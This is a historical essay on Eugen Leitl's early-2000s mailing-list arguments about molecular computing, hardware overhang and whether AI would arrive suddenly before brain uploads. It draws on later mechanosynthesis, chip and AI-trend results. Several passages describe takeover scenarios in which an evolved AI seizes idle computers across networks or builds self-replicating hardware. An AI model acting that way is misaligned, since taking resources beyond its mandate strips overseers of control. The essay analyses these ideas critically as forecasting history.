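Leitl's diagnosis of August 2000 has held up much better than his forecast of August 2001. The difficulty is connecting molecular devices and getting them all to behave alike, rather than packing them densely enough. Nanowerk gives 10⁹ to 10¹² devices per square centimetre for self-assembled layers, or 10 to 10,000 in each of Leitl's one-micrometre cells, and the upper end is plenty for a few tens of gates. Organic molecules also break down above 200 °C, while ordinary chipmaking includes steps above 400 °C, so the molecules have to be added last. The light-sensitive coatings and solvents used to pattern circuits can damage them too. *A low-tech solution to process entire metal/molecule heterostructure stacks into vertical nanopillar electronic devices* gives this damage as the main reason molecular electronics is missing from the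 industry's road maps. *Engineering Molecular Rectification* (2026), a review of molecules that pass current in one direction, calls it "highly uncertain" whether they can replace silicon parts.

### Placing atoms mechanically

The work that Leitl considered much harder has advanced since late 2025. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose papers list Merkle and Robert Freitas as co-authors, has carried out mechanically guided reactions one at a time. Its method inverts the usual scanning tunnelling microscope, in which a sharp tip scans a flat surface. The moving part is instead a flat silicon chip that serves as the workpiece, and tall molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as both tips and tools. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports that pressing a chosen spot on the chip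 against one such molecule, with no voltage applied, removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

The next step was to add material. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported doing this in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site, then used a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms there. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They made an X from nine pairs and extended some pairs into chains of four atoms. The success rate fell to 84% for the last step of the most complicated pattern.

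On bare silicon, the same tool deposited its carbon about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) replaced the tool's central germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

These results weaken Leitl's crowding objection, at least for simple reactions on a flat surface. The tools stand well apart and act one at a time, so they don't crowd each other. The experiments avoid the problem of thermal motion by running very cold, and they don't address deep or enclosed structures. They also don't answer his objection about the full cycle, since each tool works once and the operator then moves to a fresh one. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a cryonics site, concludes that the fat-fingers problem is a matter of design and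 not a prohibition, which is fair for the few reactions tried. Smalley's prediction that very few reactions would work reliably has held so far.

The method is too slow and unreliable for making computronium. At a 93% success rate per step, ten steps in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. A solid carbon cell 100 nanometres wide, the size of a large virus, contains about 180 million atoms. Even without mistakes, placing one pair of atoms per second would take nearly three years per cell. Automation should help, and AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can position individual molecules. But a cubic millimetre would still need a billion of Leitl's larger cells, so he was right to look for a process in which the cells assemble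 themselves.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who admired Drexler's first book, reached a similar view of the whole field. In a July 2026 addition to his online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995), he wrote that molecular technology keeps improving, but as something wet, random and chemical rather than as tiny rigid machinery.

### The steps that silicon took

Leitl expected silicon to keep following Moore's law for about another decade, after which molecular electronics would "smoothly take over". Silicon kept improving after that, so molecular electronics never replaced it, and chipmakers instead built something close to his second machine.

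Cerebras, a Californian company, makes wafer-sized processors. It says the model it announced in 2024 has 900,000 identical cores, each with its own memory and links to its neighbours, and 44 gigabytes of memory in total. If this processor were used like Leitl's rack, it could hold 44 billion one-byte cells. If each core updated one cell per cycle at about a gigahertz, the processor would update every cell about 20,000 times a second, 200 times as often as in the rack. IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, also puts memory next to the logic, spreading it among 256 cores so that a neural network can run without fetching data from outside the chip.

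Silicon has nearly matched the molecular film as well. The Cerebras wafer has 4 trillion transistors on 46,225 square millimetres, or about 87 per square micrometre. A basic logic gate takes four transistors, so a cell one micrometre wide could contain about 20 gates, close to the few tens that Leitl wanted. Cerebras instead groups its transistors into cores about 230 micrometres wide, which customers can program for many kinds of work, mostly AI.

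Silicon has gone far into the third dimension only in memory. In 1997 Leitl suggested that flat circuits might store 10,000 bits per square micrometre in 10 to 15 years, and he thought that would be their limit. Micron's 2022 flash memory stores about 14,600, but it needs 232 layers. Those layers are mostly idle and stay cool, whereas every layer of a solid automaton would switch constantly. Nobody has built such an automaton in silicon or in molecules.

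## Why he thought idle hardware would make AI sudden and leave uploads behind

Leitl cared about cheap molecular hardware partly because he feared what might run on it. On 1 May 2001, in a thread called "Keeping AI at bay", Damien Broderick asked him what it would mean for people to be ready for AI. Leitl replied that it meant becoming less vulnerable, and explained why he expected AI before uploads and with little warning. His reasoning had five steps:

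1. Hardware improves much faster than software that people design by hand.
2. A growing share of the hardware's capability therefore goes to waste. Reconfigurable chips, molecular electronics and fast optical networks would add to the waste, because they would be running "buggy, bloated pieces of man-made code".
3. A program bred by mutation and selection could fit the hardware far more closely. Anyone who bred an AI this way and let it onto the network, deliberately or by accident, would hand it the spare capacity at once.
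4. An upload could not use the hardware nearly so well. Nobody knows which details of a brain are safe to leave out, so programmers would have to simulate neurons at a low level, which is slow and power-hungry. On the same machine, the first upload would run many orders of magnitude slower than an evolved AI.
5. AI therefore comes first, and abruptly.

He wrote that even if the AI was not hostile, people might die as "a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism". He thought uploads could catch up once researchers found a more abstract description of what neurons do, but they had very little idea how to get one.

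Leitl gave no figure for how much slower uploads would be than AI, so the rough estimate here is not his. A human brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Suppose that 1,000 of his one-micrometre cells simulate each synapse and take 1,000 ticks at 1 terahertz to compute a millisecond of its activity. The upload would fill 100 litres, think a million times faster than a person and give off at least 290 megawatts. It would be slow only compared with an AI that needed far fewer cells, and nobody knew how few an AI would need. *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on a mirror of the LessWrong forum, supports the view that AI would be faster, calling it very unlikely that the brain's algorithms are the most efficient ones for AI, since natural selection did not design them for that purpose.

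The Extropians' own magazine had already explored the possibility that uploads would arrive before AI. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, also expected a sharp transition, to a world in which uploads reproduce quickly and wages fall, so the change could be sudden even if uploads came first.

### The replicator in a few days

In an earlier version of the argument, the AI made its own hardware. In July 1998, Leitl told another subscriber, Dan Clemmensen, that automated chemistry, DNA sequencing and reaction databases were advancing quickly, and that a device not much larger than a desktop would soon be enough to start building a self-copying molecular system. The only thing missing would be know-how roughly equal to that of a team of good human experts. He thought a new superintelligence could supply it "in a few days, probably much less", and would then have "basically optimal hardware"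 that multiplied exponentially.

In 2001 he pictured an AI exploiting molecular hardware that was already spread around the world. In his 1998 version, the AI starts on networked reconfigurable chips and invents the molecular hardware itself, which is harder to believe. If a team of good experts would be enough, human teams should have managed it too, only more slowly, and 28 years later none has. The laboratories closest to mechanical assembly are still adding carbon atoms two at a time. Faster thinking does little to speed up an experiment that has to run at its own pace, so the AI could finish in "a few days" only if calculation could replace nearly all the laboratory work.

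### What his correspondents objected to

Anders Sandberg asked the same day why the jump in software should be sudden. He argued that if Moore's law slackened for a while, companies would have a strong incentive to use existing hardware better. Leitl admitted that he had been extrapolating, without saying so, from four or five decades in which software had lagged, and he thought programmers were too attached to their tools to change. As evidence, he cited field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose wiring the user can change. Even crude evolutionary programs had found extremely compact circuits for them.

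He expected progress to be sudden because the rule that generates mutations would itself evolve, making each round of searching more efficient than the last, and the resulting program could then seize computers across the network. But he also thought the explosion might not happen if some approach from the "lunatic fringe" began to get impressive results, because everybody would then drop their old tools and rush to it.

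The evolved circuits were weaker evidence than he suggested. Damien Sullivan pointed out that one famous example worked only within a narrow temperature range. Leitl replied that the experimenters had assumed identical chips and constant conditions, and that varying both would have removed the bias. He may have been right, but a program fitted that closely to one chip can't spread to a billion others, and one evolved to run on all of them loses some of the fit that was supposed to give it the advantage.

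Sandberg pressed Leitl again the next day. From his own experience with evolving mutation rules, he thought the problem very hard, because a good rule depends on the task and vague, complex tasks may have none. He had seen no evidence that more computing power alone made programs behave more intelligently, and thought algorithms mattered a great deal. Leitl blamed the poor record of artificial evolution on tiny populations, short runs and fixed mutation rules. He also suspected, in what he called "pure speculation", that biology relied on tricks nobody had identified. But he conceded the main point, that random programs could churn forever in clouds of computronium around a star and produce nothing "if the initial set of parameters is not right". He thought getting past that barrier might take several decades of hard work.

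This concession matters more than Leitl let on. It means idle hardware can't produce AI until someone makes a discovery. His argument that AI would arrive suddenly still holds, though, because if the discovery takes decades, the stock of unused hardware keeps growing in the meantime.

Software has also improved more than he allowed. *Computing Overhang* cites a report by the US president's science advisers on a production-planning benchmark that ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000. Go fits Leitl's case better. According to *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s gained nothing from faster processors. That changed in the late 2000s with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by sampling how the game might continue. This one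 algorithm let programs use computing power that had been going to waste, but the gains that followed were steady, with each doubling of computing power adding a roughly constant amount of playing strength.

James Rogers thought Leitl overstated the importance of special hardware, since ordinary software can do anything an evolvable chip can. Leitl answered that the difference was speed. He said an AI that took a million years to say "Hello, world!" would be hard to recognise as one, and that replaying a billion years of evolution within a decade meant running it 100 million times faster than real time. Rogers asked "fast at what?" and said that, transistor for transistor, reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) had few advantages outside niche markets. Leitl was right that speed mattered, though Rogers was right about FPGAs. Neural networks advanced rapidly in the 2010s on graphics chips, which have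 fixed circuits but carry out thousands of operations at once.

By January 2002 Leitl was warning against taking hardware for granted. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, had called software the main bottleneck. Leitl replied that a machine controlling a factory has to interpret detailed images and react within 20 milliseconds, while a processor doing two billion sequential operations a second struggles even to move the images around. An evolved program would do worse, because it would need an emulator that could easily reduce performance by two orders of magnitude. He had attributed a similar penalty to uploads. His argument about AI therefore depends on the new hardware, since even a world full of ordinary idle PCs would not be enough.

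### A billion molecular computers

Atkins and Leitl argued again in April 2002, in a thread about the file-sharing program Kazaa and the fear that hidden software might exploit its users' idle machines. Atkins did not believe the spare capacity was enough to produce a superintelligence, and thought delays between machines would hold one back. Leitl said he didn't know whether the capacity was enough. He agreed that nothing would emerge spontaneously, since building such a mind would take a very large engineering effort. But he argued that many of the tasks could run separately, as in Folding@home, where volunteers' computers worked for about a day before briefly contacting the network.

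He was also thinking of much better computers. In "a decade or two" he expected about 10⁹ nodes, each with well over 10⁹ cells switching around 10¹² times a second:

10⁹ nodes × 10⁹ cells × 10¹² updates per second = 10³⁰ updates per second

Leitl did not work out how much power the network would need. At the Landauer limit, a node that erased one bit per update would give off only 2.9 watts. At Frank's practical minimum of 1 electronvolt per gate switch, a node would need 160 watts if it switched one gate per update and 4.8 kilowatts if it switched thirty. With thirty, the whole network would draw 4.8 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity output today. Silicon gates at 1,000 electronvolts per switch would need a thousand times as much.

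The links between nodes are a tighter limit. Leitl wrote "~10^10 GBit/s", but he almost certainly meant 10¹⁰ bits (10 gigabits) a second, the Ethernet speed he had just discussed. At that speed, a node would take a tenth of a second to send one bit from each of its billion cells, and each cell would update 100 billion times in that interval. Atkins had good reason to doubt that a single mind could spread itself over the network, though Leitl's answer holds for a search in which each machine works alone.

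His dates were too early. He expected the first samples of flat molecular memory to ship within the decade, give or take a few years, and ordinary processors to run at well over 10 gigahertz by then. At the end of 2008 a typical processor still ran at about 2 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop chips now reach about 6. The molecular memory of 2007 remained a laboratory demonstration. Silicon did better on the number of cells. The 4 trillion transistors on a Cerebras wafer would make about 33 billion cells of thirty gates each, but at around 1 gigahertz they would run a thousand times slower than he forecast. These wafers are also housed in data centres.

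### From "underutilization" to "hardware overhang"

Leitl called the spare capacity "underutilization". By December 2008, Yudkowsky was using the term "hardware overhang". In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting AI right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". He also imagined a slowly improving AI speeding itself up by taking over poorly defended computers, much as Leitl had in 2001.

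Sandberg, who had doubted the idea, later helped turn it into a formal argument. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common claim that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, developers will build the first human-level system when they can only just afford it, so they will have few machines left for extra copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep getting cheaper until someone finds the missing idea, and developers can then run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away. AI should therefore bring gradual change if it arrives early and sudden change if it arrives late.

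Sandberg applied this to uploads as well. If neuroscience delays them, cheap hardware will already exist when the first one works. That removes much of the contrast Leitl drew between uploads and AI, since late uploads could also arrive suddenly, even if they use the hardware less efficiently than an AI would.

The term spread quickly. Wood (2011), in *Future technology*, reports a talk in which Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, warned of "a massive hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gave a standard definition of the term as a situation in which, by the time someone develops the software for powerful AI, enough hardware already exists to run many such systems. People have since used the related phrase "compute overhang" so loosely that Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, suggested dropping it.

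### Buying time for uploads

In March 2002 Leitl wrote that he was not against AI as such, only against building one during a "window of high vulnerability", while large numbers of slow-living humans still depended on the Earth's ecosystem. Asked for remedies, he said governments and engineers should secure the world's networks, keep experiments with evolving AI off them, and track AI researchers and sales of computer clusters. He wanted nobody to build an AI smarter than a chimp or a dog until people were ready. Meanwhile, researchers should push ahead with uploading and with self-reproducing machines in space. A small group of early uploads would act as regulators until as many people as possible had uploaded, and the restrictions would then end. "I don't like half of it myself", he added.

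In June Leitl also proposed breaking up monopolies and making vendors liable for insecure systems, but said none of this guaranteed anything. In some posts he speculated about self-spreading programs and how somemight breed an AI, though he said breeding one would not be a smart idea.

Atkins (2002) put freedom ahead of tracking everyone whose work might be "a little scary", and suspected that uploading might be intractable without AI's help. When she asked what being ready would look like, Leitl answered that it meant a few million to a billion uploads, preferably off the planet. He compared his controls to the regulation of recombinant DNA research, which is strict for dangerous pathogens but has not stopped progress.

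Another subscriber, Rafal Smigrodzki, doubted that anyone could hold AI back long enough for uploading to arrive. Leitl replied that he estimated the risk differently. But he had argued that uploading was the harder technology, and he did not estimate how long AI would have to be delayed. Tracking hardware sales would do little good if, as he predicted, every home had powerful chips. He also wanted a few uploads to regulate everyone else, yet only two months later he attacked Yudkowsky's Sysop as despotic.

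### How AI arrived

Leitl has so far been right that AI would come before uploads. More than a billion people use AI, and nobody has uploaded a human brain. He was also right that automatic search would produce capable programs that people find hard to understand. The search method that worked is gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each number in a neural network to reduce the network's errors, rather than relying on random mutation. The networks also learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

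The way AI developed looks more like the exception he described in 2001. Neural networks were unfashionable until about 2012, when they began to win image-recognition contests and researchers rushed to adopt them. Developers now buy chips to train and run AI, and they can't get as many as they want. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, had anticipated this. The contributor argued that if hardware is cheap and helps, developers will already be using a lot of it before AI reaches human level, leaving little spare for a sudden jump.

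Measurements of AI ability show fast but fairly regular growth. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same update, put current growth higher, at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Leitl compared the arrival of AI to a jack-in-the-box. Repeated doublings over several years don't fit that image, although they can't rule out a later jump.

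One kind of overhang remains because training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. The machines that trained the model can therefore run many copies as soon as it is finished. devrandom (2024) estimated in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies at once. The number of capable AI workers could then jump even if their ability had improved gradually.

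Those workers might still run short of computing power for their experiments. Economists have a formula for this, in which the speed of research Y depends on labour L and computing power C, both set to 1 today. With equal weights it is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case ρ = −0.2. If L grows without limit while C stays at 1, the labour term approaches zero and Y approaches (½)⁻⁵, or 32. Research would speed up at most about thirtyfold, which would still fit a decade of software progress into four months.

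AI could therefore take off quickly without a stock of idle machines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how ordinary improvements in AI software could feed back into AI research, without a sudden jump in ability to start the process. Rapid software progress would also soon make rules based on computing power outdated, so regulators would have to follow AI companies' research as well as the hardware sales Leitl wanted to track.
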